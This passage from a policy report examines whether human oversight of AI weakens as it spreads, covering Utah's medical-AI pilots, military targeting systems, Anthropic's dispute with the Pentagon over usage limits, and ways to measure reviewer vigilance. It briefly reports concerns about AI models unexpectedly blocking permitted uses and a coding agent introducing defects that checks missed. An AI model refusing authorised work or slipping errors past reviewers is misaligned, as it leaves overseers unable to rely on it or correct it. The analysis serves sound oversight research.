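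Whether this is weaker oversight depends on the stakes. A first prescription is harder than a renewal in one respect, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis, and the AI could mistake another skin condition for acne. But a bad choice of acne cream will usually do much less damage than a bad renewal of a blood thinner, so Utah's shorter review may be proportionate. Applying the same 100-patient review to another company's first prescriptions of heart drugs would be harder to defend.

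Other checks became stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its AI, requires it to submit its terms before launch, and provides for outside auditors vetted by the state. Nolla says it worked with the medical board beforehand, whereas the board had learned of Doctronic's pilot from the news. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes outside evaluation as part of the October launch. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reports that the state has signed contracts with two large hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back.

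Looser checks are more likely to carry over within a pilot than between pilots. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Doctronic's agreement counts patients across the whole system, so it does not require a new drug to start in the first phase. If the state added an injectable during the third phase and patients renewed it 40 times in the first month, a 5% sampling rate would mean that doctors reviewed about two of those renewals, after the patients had received the drug. The state could prevent this by requiring a new round of prior approval in the amendment that adds the drug.

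Mello warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company makes big changes to a system after it has been adopted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original did. In its proposal, Doctronic called refills "an ideal starting point" and said it believed its AI could eventually help manage chronic conditions. Oskowitz imagines AI ordering and analyzing routine tests, so that each doctor could look after thousands more patients.

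The sequence is deliberate, but it runs from one medical task to another. Doctronic supported its application by citing more than 14 million of its own health chats and a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI and the doctor chose the same main diagnosis 81% of the time. It did not argue that agents had succeeded in coding or customer service. The urgent-care results are an imperfect guide, because treating a new complaint differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years.

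### The federal gap and the other states

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves open whether the AI is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene.

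The FDA's barrier is therefore easier to get around than its refusal to exempt radiology software suggests. The agency had authorized no generative AI devices by September, but a generative AI was already preparing prescriptions in Utah under a state agreement. Sandboxes like Utah's, which suspend rules so that companies can test new products, let a company avoid the comparison with an earlier device and the testing that comes with it.

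A federal bill introduced in January 2025 would have closed this gap. Under the bill, an AI could qualify as a prescriber only if both the state authorized it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

Other states have the means to follow Utah, but this doesn't show that they have done so. Arizona and Texas had already created sandboxes when Doctronic's pilot began, and Wyoming was preparing one, so these can't be responses to the pilot's results. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) also lists Delaware. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Licensing could be stricter than a sandbox if it required the AI to pass tests. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, favors this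 kind of licensing, with common standards that an AI must meet before it practices.

Utah is now trying to replace one-off agreements with general rules. On November 24, the Office published a draft law for the 2027 session that sorts medical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts first under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Doctronic's three phases appear to match these classes in order, so the same software would face different rules as its supervision loosened.

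The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Under this definition, a signature alone would not make a system assistive. A doctor who clears 100 renewals in an hour has 36 seconds for each, which may be enough for an allergy tablet but probably not for a blood thinner.

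## Military targeting: from office assistants to battle management

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean very different things at different points in an attack. Unlike Utah's draft law on medical AI, the policy doesn't define meaningful human review.

### From finding a target to striking it

US forces commonly divide an attack on a moving or newly discovered target into six steps, which they call the kill chain:

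1. **Find.** Someone or something picks out a possible target, such as a truck in drone video.
2. **Fix.** They work out what it is and exactly where it is.
3. **Track.** They keep following it.
4. **Target.** They decide whether to attack and with what weapon, and whether the expected harm to civilians rules the attack out.
5. **Engage.** They fire.
6. **Assess.** They check what they hit.

At each step of targeting, a person can do the work, approve what a machine proposes, or watch a machine that acts on its own. An army can fully automate the first three steps and still truthfully say that a person decides on every strike.

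But that decision depends on correct identification. In August 2021, US forces followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours and struck it, believing it carried explosives. The driver worked for an aid group, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People made those decisions, so human control alone doesn't prevent such mistakes. If an AI mislabeled a car at the second step, the approving officer would also be relying on a wrong identification, possibly many times a day.

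### What counts as appropriate

The phrase about human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires senior officials to approve most of them before development and again before fielding.

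The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. American diplomats have defended this as flexibility, and they have a point. A ship's crew that detects a missile six kilometers away, closing at 300 meters per second, has 20 seconds to respond, while officers planning a strike on a building may have days. A rule loose enough for the crew would require almost nothing of the planners.

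The drawback is that nobody can tell when the standard has slipped. If officers spent an hour on each target last year and spend a minute this year, the same word could describe both. The requirement also applies mainly to the weapon's design. The weapon must allow people to exercise judgment, and it could do so even if a commander left them no time to use it. However, the directive separately requires those who use the weapon to take appropriate care.

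The directive also covers weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff might, because the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act Text* (2026) covers any weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Changing the directive's "and" to "or" brings in earlier steps of the kill chain, though lawyers could still dispute whether targeting software is part of a weapon system. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

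### Missile defenses, drones and Project Maven

Armed forces first accepted autonomy for tasks where people were too slow to respond. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US warships have carried since 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. The crew chooses when to put it in automatic mode, but leaving that mode off can also be deadly. When an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died.

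During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, a land-based air and missile defense system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew accepted the classification. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and let it run largely automatically, as they would need to under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, so in this case failure led to pressure for tighter checks.

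Directive 3000.09 exempts defenses like Phalanx from senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as missiles instead of people. In 2012, this exemption covered the defense of bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 revision extended it to the defense of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The original reason was that crews would die waiting for approval, which doesn't apply when nobody is aboard. The extension is a small step, but it resembles Volokh's point that people remember a decision and forget the reason for it.

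Drones took on higher-stakes work without becoming much more autonomous. The Predator flew reconnaissance over Bosnia in 1995. In February 2001, the US Air Force test-fired a missile from one, and by October armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan. The aircraft, crews and video links already existed, so adding a missile was relatively cheap. A person still chose the target and fired. More recently, jamming in Ukraine has given both sides a reason to build drones that can follow a target on their own after losing contact with the pilot.

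Project Maven automated an earlier part of the chain. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. It used AI to pick out objects such as vehicles. Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, which was built largely by the data company Palantir and combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that US forces had used it to help find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in one Army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow.

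Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven in exercises could match the output of a targeting cell that needed about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that ratio, a target that once took ten hours of staff time would take six minutes. Much of the old work was probably copying information from one system to another, so the drop in staff time need not mean less thought about each target. But far fewer people look at each target and have a chance to notice that something is wrong.

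### From office reports to Agent Network

The military's adoption of commercial AI looks much more like the furniture firm's. In December 2025, the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial AI models for everyday work, starting with Google's Gemini. By April 2026, users had built 100,000 agents on it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said a short-staffed team had used the platform to write a report for Congress, and he called the result its best in five years.

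The platform had more than 1.2 million users, about 40% of the department's three million personnel. Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil, so the number of users reflects obedience as well as acceptance of AI.

Agent Network followed in June 2026. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The network builds on the technology behind the Maven Smart System. Officials say that it "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. They also promise rigorous testing and oversight.

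The agents can have a lot of influence even if this statement is true. If they examine 400 possible targets and show a commander three, they have set aside 397 before the commander selects one. The furniture firm had the same problem when an agent approved only for summaries began ranking loan applications. Whether the commander really selects the target depends on whether anyone can see what the agents left out and has time to look.

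The strategy behind the project put speed first. In a January 9 memo, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, told the Pentagon to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He described Agent Network as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which is broader than offering options. He also wanted the newest AI models in use within 30 days of public release. If a targeting tool's underlying model changes on that schedule, there is little time to find out whether the new model makes different mistakes.

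Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they slow down experiments and fielding. He created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memo doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is department policy, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive its requirements too. Officials who want more time for testing have to justify the delay, though none of this shows that anyone has skipped a test on Agent Network.

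### How closely people review proposed targets

Officials have not published how long commanders spend reviewing Agent Network's options or how often they reject them. The most detailed reporting on this kind of review is about Israel's war in Gaza, and Israel disputes that reporting.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely residents were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some said that, early in the war, they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a bombing, mostly to check that the target was male. They said the army let them rely on Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them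 correct.

If that rate held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been there by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch the women among them but none of the men. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that it did not use AI to identify militants and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the military's records. The six officers' accounts support one another in places, but they are too few to establish how every unit worked.

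There is less dispute that Israel uses software to produce targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, its former military chief, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a system it used in the fighting of May 2021 produced 100 a day. The military has also publicly described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites to attack.

If the officers are right, human approval had become largely a formality within weeks. Automation bias may have contributed, but the officers also described commanders demanding more targets and accepting many civilian deaths. A longer review would not have changed those decisions about how to fight the war, though fewer people might have died if a slower system had proposed fewer targets.

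### Would it have happened without office AI?

Israel's military was using the Gospel in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the US military began Project Maven in 2017. Neither needed to get used to office chatbots before letting software propose targets.

The American timetable also counts against acceptance transfer. Hegseth ordered GenAI.mil's expansion and Agent Network in the same January memo, about a month after GenAI.mil opened and well before its users had built 100,000 agents, so the success of those agents can't have led to his decision. The leadership's push to use AI everywhere better explains both projects.

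Commercial models had reached sensitive military work even earlier. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used it in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. The raid took place less than a month after GenAI.mil launched.

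Commercial AI still contributed to military systems. Maven's early software could label a truck in a picture, but it couldn't read a thousand intelligence reports and draft three plans. General-purpose language models can, and companies developed them mostly for civilian customers. Without them, Agent Network might have been much weaker or arrived much later. But the military adopting civilian technology is different from people accepting AI in targeting because they liked it for writing reports.

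Accepting AI in office work could make the military more willing to accept it in targeting in the future. Under Hegseth's memo, funding will depend mainly on how much AI systems are used and how much those systems help the mission, so a popular office tool could attract money for related projects. An officer who has built a dozen agents for paperwork may also question a targeting agent less. Researchers could look for this second effect by comparing how often heavy and light users of GenAI.mil reject Agent Network's options, among officers with similar experience who see similar cases. For now, office AI explains little about why the United States is using agents in targeting.

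### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The same model can write a report to Congress and help plan a raid, so a supplier that wants to rule out certain uses has to do it in the contract or the model itself. Anthropic tried to do this with the Pentagon. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

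Hegseth's memo instead ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. A senior official told Axios that the two prohibitions had too many gray areas, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate over individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block one. The official also said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the Maduro raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this to Axios and said its talks with the Pentagon were about the two prohibitions, not current operations. It later suggested in court that the episode was a misunderstanding, but it also submitted as evidence press reports that described the company raising concerns with Palantir.

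Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon could accept both claims and still reasonably want elected officials and the law to decide what it can do, rather than a company that could change its terms or its model before an operation. But the law gives limited guidance on autonomous weapons. No treaty specifically bans them, and Directive 3000.09 leaves "appropriate" undefined, so "any lawful use" could permit far more autonomy than the Pentagon currently says it wants.

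According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and the company refused. On March 3, he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

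Hegseth had issued the designations under two laws, and the courts have split. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained" models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The label stands for now, though Anthropic said it was considering further appeals.

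The majority read the law to cover any manipulation of a product that could deny the military its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic argued that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. That reasoning could apply to any AI company, since all of them train their models. In her dissent, Judge Henderson argued that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

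Anthropic kept its limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Its refusal is evidence against the idea that acceptance of autonomous AI carries over from low-stakes work to military use, because a company whose agents do much of the world's coding still judged them unfit for autonomous weapons. But the refusal applies only to Claude. By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to lift their ordinary restrictions for the Pentagon's unclassified work, and an official claimed that one of them had accepted "all lawful purposes". The same official admitted that the other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work, so replacing Claude meant using weaker models for that work, which the Pentagon was evidently willing to do.

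Earlier cases were similar. After thousands of its employees protested against its work on Maven, Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but other companies continued the work. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, citing international competition over AI, and ten months later supplied the first model on GenAI.mil. In September 2025, Microsoft cut an Israeli intelligence unit off from some cloud and AI services after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved its data. A supplier's limits can delay a use or make it more expensive, but the supplier can later drop them, or the customer can switch to another supplier.

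### Attempts to write firmer rules

A rule that binds the military itself would apply whichever AI model it used. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included such a rule in its draft of the annual defense bill. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that a system could fail to meet. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft requires that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic it uses to select targets.

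The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so Hegseth's board could not change it. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, so officials could learn from incidents that killed nobody, as California's DMV did when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee left out a separate proposal to ban its use in nuclear targeting.

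The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the bill isn't against autonomous weapons. Enforcement could also be weak, because the office that would have to test the systems in realistic conditions faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats then blocked the bill over the war with Iran, and that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. By mid-September, the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, and the Senate's negotiators could simply bring the committee's draft, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The AI rules could therefore still become law. In late October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong ones (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military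 Use of AI*).

International rules are further off. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on rules. On November 21, 2026, the members agreed instead to spend two more years trying to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, but said people could see it as a glass half full or half empty.

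Many campaigners want rules before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily. Their normalization argument is that some AI weapons make others acceptable, which doesn't depend on people first accepting AI in coding or office work. Activists say that some armed drones have already struck targets independently, though such use is not yet widespread. If the campaigners are right that familiarity makes these weapons more acceptable, the two extra years matter more than they would if the technology weren't advancing.

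The Pentagon is building an organization to field these systems. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the armed forces' scattered drone programs. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission is to quickly build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and its planners have asked the services to create careers in robotics.

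A single command could improve oversight, since one headquarters could apply the same tests to every drone and collect reports of every failure. It could also lobby powerfully for its own equipment, with a four-star commander, a budget and people whose promotions depend on it. A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The Senate committee's draft contains both a similar command and the rules on human judgment, so lawmakers could make the command conditional on the rules. But the officials planning the command have written that, if Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so the Pentagon could begin much of the work without accepting those rules.

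## How to measure whether oversight holds or weakens

An override rate, the share of an AI's decisions that human reviewers change or reject, doesn't show whether the reviewers are examining those decisions properly. Suppose the furniture firm's clerks overrode 9% of the agent's refund decisions last year and 2% this year. The agent may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped checking. Outsiders would face the same problem if the Pentagon published how often commanders reject Agent Network's options.

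### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate depends on three quantities:

- *e*, the AI's error rate
- *d*, the share of its errors that reviewers catch
- *f*, the share of its correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reject

Overrides consist of caught errors and wrongly rejected correct decisions:

override rate = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The errors that get through are the ones reviewers fail to catch:

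rate of missed errors = e·(1 − d)

Last year, if the agent was wrong 9% of the time and the clerks caught 90% of its errors, the override rate was 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.91 × 0.01, or about 9%. Two very different changes could bring it down to about 2%:

| | e | d | f | Override rate | Missed errors per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 9% | 90% | 1% | 9.0% | 9 |
| This year, if the agent improved | 1.2% | 90% | 1% | 2.1% | 1 |
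| This year, if the clerks stopped looking | 9% | 20% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 72 |

An agreement rate, such as the 91% that Utah published for its prescription pilot, is 100% minus the override rate, so it is just as ambiguous.

Auditing only the overrides doesn't help, and it can mislead a manager into preferring careless clerks to careful ones. If the agent improved, only 52% of this year's overrides are justified, because there are few real errors left to catch. If the clerks stopped checking closely, 91% are justified, because they object only to the most obvious mistakes.

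### Planting errors

The firm can measure *d* directly by slipping decisions it knows to be wrong into the clerks' queue and counting how many they catch. It can measure *f* in the same way with decisions it knows to be right. It can then work out the agent's real error rate from the ordinary override rate:

e = (override rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

For the careless clerks, this gives (0.0198 − 0.002) ÷ (0.2 − 0.002), or 9%, so the firm would learn that its agent had not improved. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

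*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this kind of testing and suggests replaying past near misses as well as inventing errors. For real cases, someone must first review each one without time pressure to establish the right answer. The firm can then compare that answer with what its staff catch under their normal workload.

For years, many airports have tested security officers with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When an officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. Under European Union rules, officers who score too low must retrain.

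*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at one airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more of the fake threats also did better in the covert tests. But officers caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the fake ones. Planted errors are therefore better for identifying who is good at catching threats than for estimating how many real threats get through.

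One reason is that the fake threats can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images and judged 34% of them unrealistic, in some cases because the threat was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The effect on scores may be modest, though. In a later experiment, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that removing one common flaw, threats lying at an odd angle to everything else in the bag, would raise the share of threats that officers miss from 11.7% to 12.8%.

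Scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied also rose over the four years. The officers may have improved or come to recognize the pictures, and the data can't show which. A firm that keeps planting the same few errors could likewise believe its reviewers are vigilant when they have only learned to recognize those errors.

More realistic tests are possible. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, quality staff studied how evidence normally reached each section, then submitted fake cases the same way. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that they submitted 973 fake cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognized only 51 as tests.

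AI errors may be especially hard to imitate. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of chip designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by other AI models, but only 9 of 504 artificial bugs planted in the same designs. A planted bug usually changed one visible symbol, while a real one was part of code that a model had generated to look right. Human reviewers may differ, but a firm would be wise to reuse its agent's actual mistakes where it can.

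An average *d* can also hide the cases that matter most. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors overall, but only 29% of the smallest ones, and objected to 10% of correct ratings. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and seeing its output led people to adopt its wrong answers more often than not. A lender should therefore measure *d* separately for difficult applications, which its agent is most likely to pass to a person.

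The experts in *EduPanel* also rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognized the AI's errors. A loan officer who notes a doubt but approves the loan anyway lets the error through, so *d* should count only the errors that reviewers stop.

### What the tests cost

Planted errors take up reviewers' time. If a loan officer reviews 50 applications a day and 3% of them are tests, the officer sees 1.5 tests a day and would need about 67 working days to reach 100. Buser and colleagues found that even a rough comparison between officers requires about that many, and they recommend considerably more if a low score affects someone's job. A team of ten would reach 100 tests in about seven days, which is enough tests to estimate the team's *d* to within about 8 points if it is around 80%.

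The firm must also make sure a planted error never takes effect. A fake loan is easy to cancel before the money leaves, but a fake prescription that reached a pharmacy could hurt someone. Tests can also mislead the people being tested. Buser and colleagues warn that officers screening bags who have only ever seen fake threats may report something suspicious, learn from the system that it isn't a test, and wrongly assume the bag is safe. They recommend keeping covert tests, which also cover searches by hand.

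Adding errors to test reviewers probably also makes them more alert than they would normally be, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. If the agent is wrong in 1.2% of cases and the firm adds errors to another 3%, reviewers see errors about three and a half times as often as they otherwise would. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. Combining several people's answers didn't solve the problem, because most of them made the same mistake.

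Planted errors also test only what reviewers can see. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. If the furniture firm's agent copies customers' bank details to the wrong place while preparing a correct refund, a test built from bad refunds won't show whether reviewers would notice. The firm would need to plant errors in the agent's record of its actions as well.

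### When reviewers should look less

Even a fall in *d* can have a good explanation, since it makes little sense to spend ten minutes checking work that is almost never wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a sensible reviewer would check. Suppose it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error that is there, 10 minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with the consequences if it gets through. Checking is worthwhile only while the AI's error rate is above a threshold:

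threshold = 5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

Above this threshold, the best checking time is 5 × ln(e ÷ threshold) minutes, where e is the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each case and will catch 92% of the errors. If the AI improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, the reviewer should spend less than a minute on each case and will catch only 15%. In both cases, the reviewer misses about 8.5 errors per thousand cases.

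In this model, the warning sign is a rise in missed errors when the stakes haven't changed. A shorter review or a lower *d* doesn't show that oversight has weakened. The model assumes that reviewers know the AI's true error rate, but they may badly underestimate it if they have carried their trust over from another task. Lijo tested the effect of such an underestimate with an AI reviewer checking business briefs. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The experiment did not include human reviewers.

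As errors get rarer, real people may also become less attentive than they should be according to the model. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI gets more accurate. A better agent would probably still be an improvement for the refund clerks, because with an error rate of 1.2%, *d* could fall from 90% to 25% before missed errors returned to last year's nine per thousand.

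The number of decisions matters as well as the error rate. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Indicators for comparing fields

Few institutions plant errors or publish the results, so researchers also need signs they can find in contracts, rules and records. The eight signs below would work in finance, medicine and the military as well as in software. The first seven are about oversight, and the last is about whether acceptance has spread from another field.

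| Indicator | Strict checks carry over | Checks weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a new use | Full review begins again | The new use inherits looser review from an old one |
| Time per review | Steady, or falls without more missed errors | Falls while missed errors rise |
| Irreversible actions | The share needing prior approval holds or rises | The share falls |
| Removal of review | Takes more evidence where mistakes cost more | Follows a calendar, or a count that ignores the stakes |
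| Evaluator | Independent, with access to full records | The developer or user of the AI judges itself |
| Response to incidents | Checks tighten until someone shows the problem is fixed | Checks stay the same, or soon loosen again |
| Definition of human control | Stays as demanding or becomes more so | Expands to include a signature or a later appeal |
| Reason for a new use | Results from that use | Success in another field, which indicates acceptance transfer |

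A new use can begin undeclared through function creep, so researchers should check what the agent actually does as well as what the institution has declared. Skipping a full review of a new use doesn't always weaken oversight. For example, a second store that sells the same furniture to similar customers may not need to repeat the first store's tests.

One measure of oversight is how long people spend on each review. *Looks Fine to Me* tested this with 36 people using a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't detect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found and fixed the defect, and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference exaggerates how much longer careful checking takes.

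Measuring activity is a poor substitute for measuring time. People who resolved the defects spent a larger share of the task without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, so software that counts clicks could rate them as less engaged. Confidence is also a poor substitute, since people rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect.

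A fall in the share of all actions that need human approval may be harmless or even deliberate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Much of the rise in automatic approval among users of coding agents also involved work they could undo. Counting irreversible actions separately helps distinguish such changes from weaker oversight, unless the firm relabels irreversible actions as reversible.

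The timing and content of the approval matter too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking for approval after an irreversible action only notifies the person, and that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in its details. A manager might approve a plan to refund 200 customers without seeing that one refund has an extra zero.

A study by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), provides some baseline data for agents in general. Of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Repeating the survey would show whether agents are running for more steps before someone intervenes, but researchers would need to analyze each field separately, since a rise could come entirely from coding. The amount of review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. The same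 paper cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet to reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

**Removal of review.** Lijo's model gives the minimum evidence a firm needs before it removes review. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold, the firm needs about 3 ÷ threshold checks in a row without an error. For the 0.85% threshold above, that is 352 checks. If a mistake wasted 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the threshold would fall to about 0.08% and the firm would need about 3,600 checks. A lender that used its refund department's 352-check rule for loans would therefore weaken the norm, even though the rule was the same.

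A clean record is weaker evidence of a low error rate if the reviewers are careless. If they catch half of the errors, 352 checks that find none show only that the error rate is probably below 1.7%.

*Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls for reviewers who are independent, have manageable caseloads and record their reasons for overriding the AI. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information. An outside evaluator may be only superficially independent if the company chooses which cases the evaluator sees.

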